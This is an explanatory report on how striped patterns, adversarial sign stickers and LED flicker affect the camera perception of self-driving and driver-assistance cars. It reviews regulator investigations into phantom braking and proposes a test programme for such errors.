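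Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns carried over from one research network to another. Both successful combinations misled the same car's stop-sign recognition, but that car still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly. One of the two patterns came from the sticker method, which had misled other research networks less than 20% of the time. A commercial system can therefore be easier to mislead than a research network, although most of the commercial systems tested were much harder to mislead.

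#### What the cars remembered

Wang and colleagues also found that most of the cars store a sign once they have detected it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An ordinary tracker usually discards an object within about three seconds.

This memory has opposite effects on missed signs and false ones. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and a pattern deceives it at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the pattern has to work every time. To create a false sign, it has to work only once:

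chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

If x = 0.5 and the pattern has five chances, it hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues used measurements from six research networks to estimate one method's success rate at 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating one. They did not test false signs on the cars.

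They suggest that this memory is a major reason why the attacks failed, but their results support this only weakly. The one car without such a memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the one car that the patterns deceived had one. Other differences in the software must also matter. The low speed also gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

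The memory is a disadvantage with everyday stripes. If a striped hazard board looked like a stop sign for one second, a car with this design might store the mistake until it had passed the board. In the tests, a detected sign only appeared on the driver's display, but a car that obeys signs by itself might stop.

### Stripes that only the camera records

Some stripes appear in the camera's image but not on the road. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of a picture one after another. If a lamp flickers during this time, some rows receive more light than others, and the picture shows bands. People see steady light because the flicker is too fast for their eyes to follow.

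*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called GhostStripe that uses this effect. The researchers lit a traffic sign with an LED lamp and matched its flicker to the camera and the car's movement. In the best runs, a sign classifier gave the same wrong label in more than 94% of frames. The detector that located the sign was hardly affected, so the stripes changed how the software classified the sign without making an object appear or disappear. The attack worked less well in strong daylight and with longer exposures, and the researchers did not test it on a complete driving system. They suggest countermeasures such as cameras that expose all rows at once, a second camera with different settings, and maps that record where the signs are.

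#### Ordinary LED flicker

Ordinary lamps and displays flicker too, because many LEDs control their brightness by switching on and off rapidly. *RIFLE* (2025) describes the resulting light and dark stripes in phone pictures of LED and OLED displays. According to *VDFP* (2026), shorter exposures usually make the stripes worse.

How a flashing light appears to a car's camera depends on how much of the picture it fills. If a camera reads 1,080 rows in 16 milliseconds and a lamp flashes 500 times a second, each flash cycle lasts 2 milliseconds, or 135 rows, so a display that filled the picture would show eight bands. A traffic light 30 rows tall takes only 0.44 milliseconds to read, less than a quarter of a cycle, so it will usually look entirely lit or entirely dark, and may change from one frame to the next. The driving-software company TIER IV notes in its camera documentation, *What is the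 LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, that flicker makes it hard to tell which colour is lit, and that lidar and radar cannot help because they do not detect colour.

Stripes across the road itself are less likely. Daytime exposures are short enough to record them, but sunlight is far brighter than the lamps. Exposures are longer at night. A 10-millisecond exposure would cover five full cycles of the example lamp, so every row would receive the same amount of light and the bands would vanish. Large LED message boards are the most likely source because they are bright enough to show up by day. Their flicker isn't synchronized with the camera, so the bands usually drift across the picture, and any wrong label would tend to change with them. None of these studies tested whether a detector labels such bands as objects.

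Flashing lights can also hide a real object. In *PaniCar* (2025), a research detector's confidence in a vehicle fell from 0.98 to 0.03 when the vehicle's emergency lights were on. The pictures came from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, but the detector was not Tesla's. The effect occurred mainly in the dark. Carmakers have reason to take flicker seriously even if it never causes a phantom obstacle. The engineering association IEEE (2025) covers flicker in its standard for car-camera image quality.

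### How many errors survive tracking

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. If a detector produces a false positive in one frame in 10,000, it produces 10.8 an hour. Suppose the tracker ignores any object that does not appear in five frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given frames are all wrong is 1 in 10^20, so five wrong frames in a row would occur about once in 100 billion years of driving.

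Now suppose that an error repeats in the next frame with probability 0.9. The chance of four repeats is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so if all 10.8 errors an hour are new, roughly 7 of them get past the tracker. If the rate of one frame in 10,000 includes repeats, only about one new error begins each hour, because each error lasts ten frames on average, and about 0.7 an hour get past the tracker. Even the lower rate would mean a false obstacle every hour and a half of driving.

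Random camera noise resembles the independent case, but a fixed pattern of stripes is much closer to the case where an error tends to repeat in the next frame. The 0.9 is invented, and the true value will differ between patterns and fall as the view changes. At 0.9, a tracker would have to require detections in 23 consecutive frames to remove nine in ten of the errors. That takes about three-quarters of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 21 metres.

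#### A simulated car that always stopped

Tracking also helps with missed objects, because after one good detection the software can keep track of an object through several frames in which the detector misses it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They filmed altered stop signs from 4 to 45 metres away and recorded how often four detectors found them. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates and had it drive towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

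The car never ran the sign, although the patterns caused up to 71.2% of detections to fail. In every run, the tracker picked up the sign before the car had to brake, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres from the sign. At 15 to 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, more than enough for the tracker to pick it up.

The 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres this detector could not find even an unaltered sign. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

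The simulation removed detections at random, so its errors were independent, which probably makes tracking look better than it is. A car at 30 mph takes about 11 frames to go from 20 metres to 15 metres from the sign. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of missing the sign, the chance of missing it in all 11 is practically zero. If the misses came in long runs instead, the car could miss the sign throughout that stretch in nearly one approach in ten.

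When Wang and colleagues designed a pattern to account for braking distance and the rest of the system, the rate at which the car ran the sign rose by around 70%. A car's other software is therefore a safeguard against patterns designed for one network alone, but a determined attacker can plan around it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the failed attacks as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware.

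An everyday pattern isn't planned this way, so it would have to cause a lasting error at the right distance by chance. This should be rare for any one fence or shadow.

### What lidar and radar add

How well lidar and radar can correct a camera depends on what the stripes are.

| Scene | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Painted hatching | A flat surface; the paint usually returns a stronger pulse than the asphalt | No echo from an obstacle |
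| Shadow of a railing | A flat surface; the shadow does not show | No echo from the shadow, but often a strong one from a metal railing beside it |
| Fence across a bend | The distance to the bars, mixed with points from behind them | A clear echo from metal, a weak one from dry wood |

Lidar can also help when software mistakes the edge of a shadow for a lane line. Because lidar supplies its own light, a painted line changes the strength of the returning pulse but a shadow does not. Tyre marks are harder to rule out this way, because rubber on asphalt may slightly alter the return. Lidar can also correct a stereo camera's false distance to a fence, and it should have given the true distance in the Florida vehicle test.

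Lidar is better at ruling out tall obstacles than low ones. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, a barrier one metre tall spans about four of them at 130 metres. If nothing reflects them at that distance, there is almost certainly no barrier. A plank 20 centimetres tall could fall between two beams at that range, though at 50 metres it would span two. A car at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres for a hard stop but nearly 130 metres for a gentle one, so lidar can usually settle whether a dark band is a shadow or a plank in time for a hard stop, but perhaps not for a gentle one.

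#### Where fusion can fail

Lidar may get no echo from distant wet asphalt, because its pulses strike the road at a shallow angle and the wet surface can reflect most of their light away from the car. The software must not treat a missing echo as a measurement of flat, empty road. Radar has trouble with stationary objects because many car radars measure height poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can produce an echo much like that of a stopped car. If engineers make the software discount such echoes, radar is less able to confirm or reject a stationary obstacle that the camera reports.

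Barred shadows are especially difficult because they lie close to the railings that cast them. A camera measures distance less accurately than direction, so software that mistakes the shadow for a barrier may match it with lidar points from the real railing a few metres behind. The camera and lidar data would then seem to confirm each other. This may do no harm on a straight road, where the railing is beside the lane, but on a bend the railing can be directly ahead.

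The result also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. In an invented example, a camera produces 0.7 lasting false positives an hour and detects 99% of real obstacles. A lidar produces 0.1 an hour and detects 98%. The two miss obstacles independently, and the lidar wrongly confirms 1% of the camera's false positives.

| Rule for braking | False alarms an hour | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
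| Camera alone | 0.7 | 1% |
| Both sensors must report an object | 0.007 | 3% |
| Either sensor may report an object | about 0.8 | 0.02% |

A car that brakes when either sensor reports an object will still brake for stripes that the camera mistakes for one. If both sensors must agree, almost all the false alarms disappear, but the car misses three times as many real obstacles as it would with the camera alone. Real software can instead weigh each sensor by how well it works at that distance and in that weather, and so have fewer false alarms and miss fewer obstacles than the camera alone, but it still has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree.

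### Cameras alone or more sensors

In 2025, Elon Musk argued that lidar and radar can reduce safety by conflicting with the cameras. A car with only cameras avoids these conflicts. It also costs less to build, so a carmaker can put more cars on the road and collect more footage for training. Tesla's robotaxis show that a car without lidar can carry passengers.

Camera-only software can also test whether a striped patch is flat by measuring how it moves in the image. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a shadow on the road 30 metres ahead and the top of a half-metre barrier 20 metres ahead both appear 100 pixels below the horizon. After the car has moved five metres, which takes 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h, the shadow is 120 pixels below the horizon and the top of the barrier is 133 pixels below it, a difference of 13 pixels that is easy to measure.

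Stripes can defeat this check the same way they defeat a stereo camera. If the bars of a shadow lie across the road 12 centimetres apart, a car at 50 km/h passes nearly four of them between frames. Software that matches a bar with a different one in the next frame will misjudge the bar's movement, much as wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films. The car's record of its own speed helps prevent this.

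The argument for using several kinds of sensor is that they fail for different reasons, which matters for missed hazards as well as for shadows. The vehicle in *PaniCar*, for example, would still reflect lidar pulses and radio waves while its emergency lights dazzled a camera. Waymo's comparison also supports using several kinds, since visibility was best with all three.

The argument favours lidar in the case of stripes. Conflict between sensors is an engineering problem, but when a camera system detects a barrier and lidar measures flat road at close range, the lidar is very likely right, and removing it would only hide the disagreement. Neither company's claim settles whether lidar makes a car safer overall. A fair comparison would run the same car over the same roads with and without the extra sensors. It would count both missed hazards and needless stops, which drivers report as unexplained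 braking.

Either design can slow the car gently while it checks a doubtful detection, instead of choosing at once between a full stop and no response. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects a doubtful dark band 130 metres ahead. If it slows at 1 metre per second squared for one second, it loses less than 4 km/h, while its camera captures 30 more frames and gets 27 metres closer. The car can still stop before the band by then braking at about 3.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. A driver behind would barely notice the first second of braking. This works less well on a bend, where a railing and its shadow may come into view only 40 or 50 metres ahead, leaving the car no room to wait.

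## Unexplained braking on public roads

American drivers have complained to the government more than a thousand times about Teslas that slowed sharply on a clear road. Many mentioned shadows on the road surface, so their complaints are directly relevant to whether stripes can make a car brake. Drivers have made similar complaints about Hondas, and hard stops have injured test drivers in robotaxis. These records show how cars behave in ordinary traffic, which an experiment cannot, but they rarely include what the car had detected.

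### The Tesla investigation

On 16 February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 that slowed unexpectedly while a driver-assistance system controlled their speed. Drivers called the fault phantom braking and said it came without warning, often several times on one drive. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints in nine months, none involving a crash. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars.

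The agency closed the case, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. It lists no crashes or injuries.

Typically, a car at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is gentle braking, at about 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second requires about 9 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. The middle of both ranges, 15 mph in two seconds, is about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

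The moderate cases help explain why nobody crashed. Suppose a car at 70 mph brakes at that middle rate, with another car one second, or 31 metres, behind it. When the second driver reacts a second and a half later, the gap has shrunk by less than 4 metres. By then the first driver has probably pressed the accelerator, which is how most of those who complained overrode the system. NHTSA found that the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

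NHTSA said it closed the case because the slowdowns had posed little demonstrated hazard to drivers, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also reports. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect, and its decision does not establish what caused the slowdowns.

### Shadows in the complaints

Many of the drivers described a fast road with shadows on it in sunny weather. Early in its investigation, in a letter of 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for its tests of how well the system handled "shadow patterns". The same request covered more than a dozen other conditions, including metal bridges, S-shaped bends, oncoming traffic, large lorries, glare from the horizon and dirt on the camera.

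Several of these conditions occur together. A low sun produces both long shadows and glare, and the girders of a metal bridge can cast bars of shadow across the road and also return strong radar echoes. A driver who remembers sun and shadows may therefore not have identified what made the car brake.

Shadows are also common on sunny roads whether or not a car brakes. Suppose 60% of motorway driving with the system on takes place in sun and shadow. If 60% of the slowdowns also happen there, they are no more frequent per mile than elsewhere. If 90% do, they are six times as frequent. NHTSA's closing document gives neither percentage, so "many complaints" could fit either case.

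A second clue is that NHTSA found some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits an error caused by shadows, because a radar gets no echo from a shadow and could have contradicted the camera. But the new software also had to estimate the distance and speed of every vehicle without radar, so it could have made new mistakes about oncoming lorries. Comparing 2021 model-year cars built with radar to later cars without it, on similar roads, would have shown how much removing radar mattered, though not whether shadows caused the braking.

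#### Recordings that could settle the question

In July 2024, the agency asked Tesla for more details of 148 video clips that an earlier review had classed as false-positive slowdowns (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024)). For each clip, it wanted the car's speed before and after the slowdown, how long the slowdown lasted and how hard the car braked. For complaints and other reports, it also asked what target the car had detected.

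That last item matters most for stripes, because if the software reported an obstacle exactly where a barred shadow lay, the shadow would be the likely cause. If 15 of the 148 clips showed this, and the clips were typical, barred shadows would account for about 10% of the false alarms, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

Tesla's answers to such questions may never become public, because American law lets carmakers request confidentiality for business information. In a separate investigation of Autopilot, Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so NHTSA had no public version to release, according to its *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022).

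Owners also sued in August 2022, alleging that a defect makes the cars detect obstacles that do not exist (*Class Action Complaint*, 2022). That is a reasonable guess from what a driver can observe, but it is not a court's finding. A driver would notice much the same thing if the car slowed down for a real vehicle in the next lane or because it had the wrong speed limit.

### Honda's emergency brakes

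The Honda complaints concern automatic emergency braking, which monitors for collisions even when a person is doing all the driving. Tesla's slowdowns came from the systems that control cruising speed, and NHTSA treated them as separate from emergency braking. The Honda cases may matter to more drivers, because the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024.

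NHTSA opened its first Honda investigation five days after the Tesla one. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among an estimated 1,732,000 Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024 the agency moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, and added newer cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) covers CR-Vs from 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reports that the expanded investigation involved almost 3 million vehicles and 1,294 complaints.

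From all its sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the fault. Because there were more injury incidents than crashes, the braking alone apparently hurt some people.

In January 2025, the agency did the same with a second case, which covers 295,125 Insights and Passports (NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025)). At this stage, investigators examine the cars themselves, having previously relied on complaints and crash data (TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025)).

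| Cars | Number covered | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints per 1,000 cars | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, to June 2026 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, to April 2024 | almost 3 million | 1,294 | about 0.4 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, to January 2025 | 295,125 | 106 | about 0.4 | 3 |

Tesla owners complained roughly four times as often per car as Honda owners, but only the Honda cases include crashes, so the complaint rate is a poor guide to the danger. Emergency braking is designed to be hard, which probably explains much of the difference in crashes.

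Publicity may explain some of the difference in complaints. NHTSA received 354 complaints about Teslas in the nine months before it announced its investigation and 404 in the 11 weeks after. The agency noted that complaints had risen around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news reports about it.

#### Honda's explanation

Honda examined 412 reports about the Insight and Passport and suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits, according to TFLcar. Honda also said that its dealers' technicians could not reproduce the braking and had told customers that it was normal.

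The first point could be true of some complaints. For example, a system may brake for a car turning off the road ahead when the driver has already judged that it will be gone in time. The second is weak evidence, at least for any error that depends on light. The sun moves about 15 degrees an hour, so a railing's shadow will have a different length and angle when a technician drives the same road two hours later, and it will be absent if the car is tested in a workshop.

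The Honda complaints are less closely tied to stripes than the Tesla ones, because the Hondas do not rely on a camera alone. *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a summary of the Accord and CR-V case, lists the camera, radar and software among the components concerned. A radar echo from a metal bridge or a parked car on a bend could lead to the same complaint as a shadow. Even with radar, these cars evidently still braked when drivers could see no obstacle.

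It is unclear whether NHTSA still had the two Honda cases open in late 2026. Honda had filed 14 safety recalls in the United States that year by 16 October. SlashGear's *Faulty Tire Sealant Bottles Cause Honda To Recall Thousands Of Cars* (2026) describes recalls over tyre-repair kits, rear subframes, side airbags and rear-view cameras, but none over emergency braking.

### Hard stops in robotaxis

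Waymo's and Zoox's cars carry lidar as well as cameras and radar, so they should be better than a Tesla at telling a shadow from an obstacle. They still brake hard without an obvious reason. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on injuries to the companies' test drivers, using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency.

The records include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* puts the number at "upwards of 20" and lists back pain among the injuries. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, mostly from hard braking. BGR reports that one driver was off work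 for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop in Phoenix.

BGR also reports that some of Zoox's stops were responses to debris that did not exist. According to SlashGear, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking hard for false detections in July 2026. The Zoox reports are stronger evidence of phantom obstacles than the Tesla complaints because they identify what the software falsely detected. They also show that having several kinds of sensor does not remove the problem.

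But "debris" is the software's classification, which may not match what was on the road. The software might mistake a tyre mark or a patch of tar in a camera image for debris. It might also mistake exhaust fumes or spray detected by lidar for debris, which would have nothing to do with stripes. The accounts of these stops do not distinguish between such causes.

The workplace injury records also can't show how often the cars brake falsely, because they include only the stops that hurt an employee and there is no matching figure for miles driven. Test cars may also run software that the company has not yet released to its passenger fleet, in which case passengers would experience fewer of these errors.

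Crash reports are no better for this purpose. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared driverless cars with human drivers, it first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records from the 2021 to 2024 reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies are more likely than private drivers to report every qualifying crash, and that minor impacts can damage expensive sensors, which pushes more crashes over the reporting threshold. These problems make it hard to compare crash rates. A more basic problem for studying phantom braking is that a car that stops for nothing on an empty street does not appear in the data, because it has not crashed.

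### Gates and chains that cars hit

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error, failing to stop for real objects. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in about 1,200 of them because of collisions with chains, gates and other barriers, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that lists incidents involving robots. Waymo had earlier recalled 672 cars after an empty one hit a telephone pole at 8 mph in Phoenix in May 2024.

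NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo that same month. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation started with 22 incidents and aimed partly to find out how well the cars avoided stationary and "semi-stationary" objects. According to the Daily Dot, the update for the later recall took effect in December 2024, about five months before the recall.

A chain or a barred gate is a real obstacle, but it has little surface for a lidar to detect. If the lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. At 10 metres, the beams are less than 2 centimetres apart, so at least one should hit the chain. A car moving at 10 mph could still stop in time, because it needs less than 2 metres of hard braking. If the cars were moving slowly, as they usually would be near a gate, the sensors probably detected the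 barrier and the software discounted the few points that came from it. The software might have treated them as noise or as part of the background, since most of the beams pass between the bars of a gate and hit whatever is behind it.

A barred gate and its shadow look much alike to a camera, and only a few lidar points from the gate tell them apart, so software can mistake either one for the other. A setting that removes false alarms from shadows may therefore let the car drive into the gate.

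### From a complaint to a cause

To trace a stop to a striped pattern, an investigator would need the camera images, the software's record of what it detected and where, and any other sensor readings from that moment. A driver's complaint contains none of these. The driver reports that the car braked on an empty road, along with whatever else seemed relevant, often after reading other people's complaints. In the Tesla case, NHTSA did not publicly attribute any individual stop to a shadow, a railing or a road marking.

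Repeated incidents involving the same car might help narrow down the cause. NHTSA lists 25,731 reports received by Tesla and 3,547 distinct vehicles. If both figures refer to the same reports, there are about seven reports per listed car, and only about one Tesla in 200 is on the list. A car that brakes repeatedly at one spot is probably reacting to something fixed there, perhaps the shadow of a bridge or an overhead sign, while a car that brakes in many places may have a badly aligned camera. Some owners also report more incidents than others. Knowing where each incident happened would help distinguish between these explanations.

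The records also don't count the times when nothing went wrong. If each of the 695,000 Teslas drove 5,000 miles a year for four years with the system on, an invented figure, the total would be 13.9 billion miles, or about one report for every 540,000 miles. If drivers reported only one slowdown in a hundred, also an invented figure, the true rate would be about one every 5,400 miles, which many owners would notice within a year or two. In either case, the cars passed an enormous number of shadows without braking, and calculating a rate for shadows would require a count of those too. In its 2022 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage driven with the system on, which would replace the invented mileage but not the invented reporting rate.

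Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected slowdowns, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better software is the most likely explanation for much of this decline, which would be reassuring about shadows. But publicity also faded, some owners may have stopped using the system, and others may have grown used to pressing the accelerator and stopped filing complaints.

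## How to test a car for errors caused by stripes

Under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking, new cars will be tested for whether they brake needlessly for a steel plate lying in the road, but not for a shadow. Most of the rule concerns stopping for vehicles and pedestrians. Two short tests cover needless braking, which the rule calls false activation.

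### What regulators test

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it drives at the same speed through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary dummy cars. The government rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires that in both tests the car add less than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to whatever the driver applies.

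Neither scene contains a striped pattern, and the track conditions exclude most such patterns. Within two metres of the car's path, the road may have at most two painted lines, which must be straight and parallel. The surface must be uniform and free of large cracks. The car can't pass under a bridge or overhead sign, and nothing except the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of the path. A one-metre-high railing at that distance would cast its shadow onto the middle of the path only when the sun was less than 8 degrees above the horizon.

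The pass mark also allows some braking that passengers would notice. A car that slowed at 2.4 metres per second squared for three seconds would pass, despite losing 26 km/h. The consumer group Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that very light braking is hard to tell from wind and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* uses the same two scenes for lorries but is stricter, counting a warning as a false positive even if the lorry does not brake.

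NHTSA calls its two tests "by no means comprehensive". ASC, an industry group, objected that a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular test. The agency answered that it cannot test every situation, and that these two tests stop known weaknesses from coming back. Steel plates had been difficult for some sensors, probably because they can return a strong radar echo. The rule has no similar test for the patterns that are difficult for cameras.

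The standard applies to most cars built from 1 September 2029. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving that date to 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A carmakers' association had already asked a federal court to review the standard. The court put that case on hold in February 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that it was still on hold in spring 2026.

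Lorry drivers have also told regulators about shadows. An article on the delay in a trucking magazine, Land Line's *NHTSA*, recalls an earlier consultation on emergency braking for lorries, in which drivers blamed false activations on shadows from an overpass or guardrails on a curve. Like the Tesla owners, these drivers could not see what the system had detected.

#### The UN rules

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans in many countries outside the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, it took effect on 22 January 2020, and an amendment that took effect on 30 September 2021 revised its tests for false reactions. The original tests came from a rule for heavy vehicles on motorways, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that nobody had checked whether they suited cars in towns.

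The UN tests include a curved road and a turn, which NHTSA called relevant to real driving but did not adopt. They also include a scene similar to the American test in which a car drives through a gap between two others. NHTSA describes these scenes as testing whether a car brakes for real objects outside its path, and its description includes no shadows or painted patterns.

Delegates were still working on the problem in 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper on false activation from that September and a November proposal to adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) is a draft national rule based on a newer version of the UN text.

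The UN's regulation on automated driving systems, which delegates drafted for adoption in 2026, combines an audit of the carmaker's safety case with simulation, track tests, road tests and reports from cars in service. Under this kind of system, whether anyone tests a car on striped shadows depends largely on whether the maker has identified them as a hazard.

#### Two process standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken. Under this standard, the maker looks for triggering conditions, such as a railing's shadow that makes a car brake, judges how dangerous each one is, improves the design and then searches for conditions that nobody had listed. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including whether the training and test data represent the roads where the car will drive. Both standards describe a process and set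 no pass mark for stripes or any other pattern.

NHTSA considered accepting records of such a process in place of its two tests. Volkswagen and the parts supplier ZF supported the idea, but Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict every false positive. The agency kept the tests, though it thought makers who follow process standards in good faith are more likely to produce safe cars. Using both makes sense because a maker's own analysis can cover thousands of patterns and a track test shows what the finished car does.

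### Listing everyday patterns

Tests for stripes should start with images of ordinary roads, because engineers who list striped patterns from memory will leave out those they have never noticed. A company with a fleet could take one random frame from each kilometre of its recordings. Sampling by distance keeps traffic jams and red lights from filling the collection with near-identical scenes.

People then mark every striped or barred pattern, regardless of how the car's software classified it, and record its type, such as a railing's shadow, a picket fence, tyre marks, a hatched area or a warning board. They also count how often each type occurs, because a high error rate for one pattern is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them a car passes in a day.

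Next, the testers measure the properties that might matter. The ranges below are invented examples for the barred shadow of a railing. A real programme would take its ranges from the road images.

| Property | How to measure it | Example range |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Distance from one bar to the next | 8 to 30 cm |
| Contrast | (light − dark) ÷ (light + dark) | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Angle | Direction of the bars relative to the road | 0 to 90 degrees |
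| Colour | Difference in hue between the light and dark bars | none to slight |
| Size | Share of the lane's width that the pattern covers | 10 to 100% |
| Distance | From the camera to the nearest bar | 5 to 80 m |
| Lighting | Height and direction of the sun, and cloud cover | sun 5 to 60 degrees high |

If the light bars have a brightness of 200 and the dark ones 50, as in the stereo-camera example, the contrast is 150 ÷ 250, or 0.6.

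Testers should first change one property at a time, so that any difference in the result has a known cause. With six settings for each of the seven properties, this takes one standard scene and 35 variations. Testing every combination would take 6^7, or 279,936 scenes.

Moving a striped pattern farther from the camera also brings its bars closer together in the image. To keep that spacing constant, the distance between the bars on the pattern must increase in proportion to the pattern's distance from the camera. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, bars 12 centimetres apart at 20 metres appear 12 pixels apart, and at 40 metres they need to be 24 centimetres apart to appear the same. Running the test with and without this adjustment separates the effect of distance from the effect of the spacing in the image.

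Some errors will appear only when certain properties occur together, such as a low sun and a particular angle of the bars. Changing two properties at a time adds 525 scenes, which is manageable in simulation. Combinations of three or more are better tested with a search program or recordings of real roads.

### Pairing each scene with one that has no stripes

A car may brake in a striped scene for some other reason, such as a vehicle in the next lane. The test therefore needs a second scene that is identical except for the stripes. Deleting a striped shadow would also make the road brighter, so the tester should replace the stripes with even shade of the same average brightness. For stripes of equal width with brightness values of 200 and 50, that average is 125.

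Suppose a detector runs on 2,000 such pairs and reports a false object in both scenes of 5 pairs, only in the striped scene of 14, and only in the plain scene of 3. Something other than the stripes probably caused the errors in the 5 pairs. The other 17 pairs show the effect of the stripes. If stripes made no difference, the error in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur in the striped scene or the plain one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3, in either direction, would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The stripes seem to have added 11 errors (14 minus 3) in 2,000 scenes, or about one in 180.

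Two more scenes make the comparison more informative. The first keeps the bars but spaces them irregularly. If the errors vanish, the regular spacing caused them, which would point to a matching error like those of stereo cameras. The second puts a real railing or gate across the lane, where the car has to stop. This scene is needed because a car that ignores everything with bars would pass any false-braking test, and Waymo cars have hit gates and chains.

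### Four stages

The cheapest tests come first, because they can cover the most patterns. Each later stage covers fewer patterns or gives the tester less control, but is closer to real driving.

| Stage | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | False objects in the car's path, their confidence scores, distance error | Nothing steers or brakes |
| Closed-loop simulation | The same, plus how long each error lasts, extra braking and speed lost | Simulated images differ from real ones |
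| Closed track | The same, on the finished car | Few runs, and little control over the sun |
| Recorded fleet data | False objects per thousand striped scenes, for each type of pattern | The recording does not change when new software brakes |

**Still images** should include real photographs as well as simulated ones. The tester should record confidence scores even when they fall below the software's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the highest score for a false barrier in 3,000 scenes is 0.08, the car has a wide margin. If several scores are between 0.45 and 0.5, slightly different light might cause an error, although neither case produces a false object. Tests of cars with stereo cameras need image pairs and a laser measurement of the true distance.

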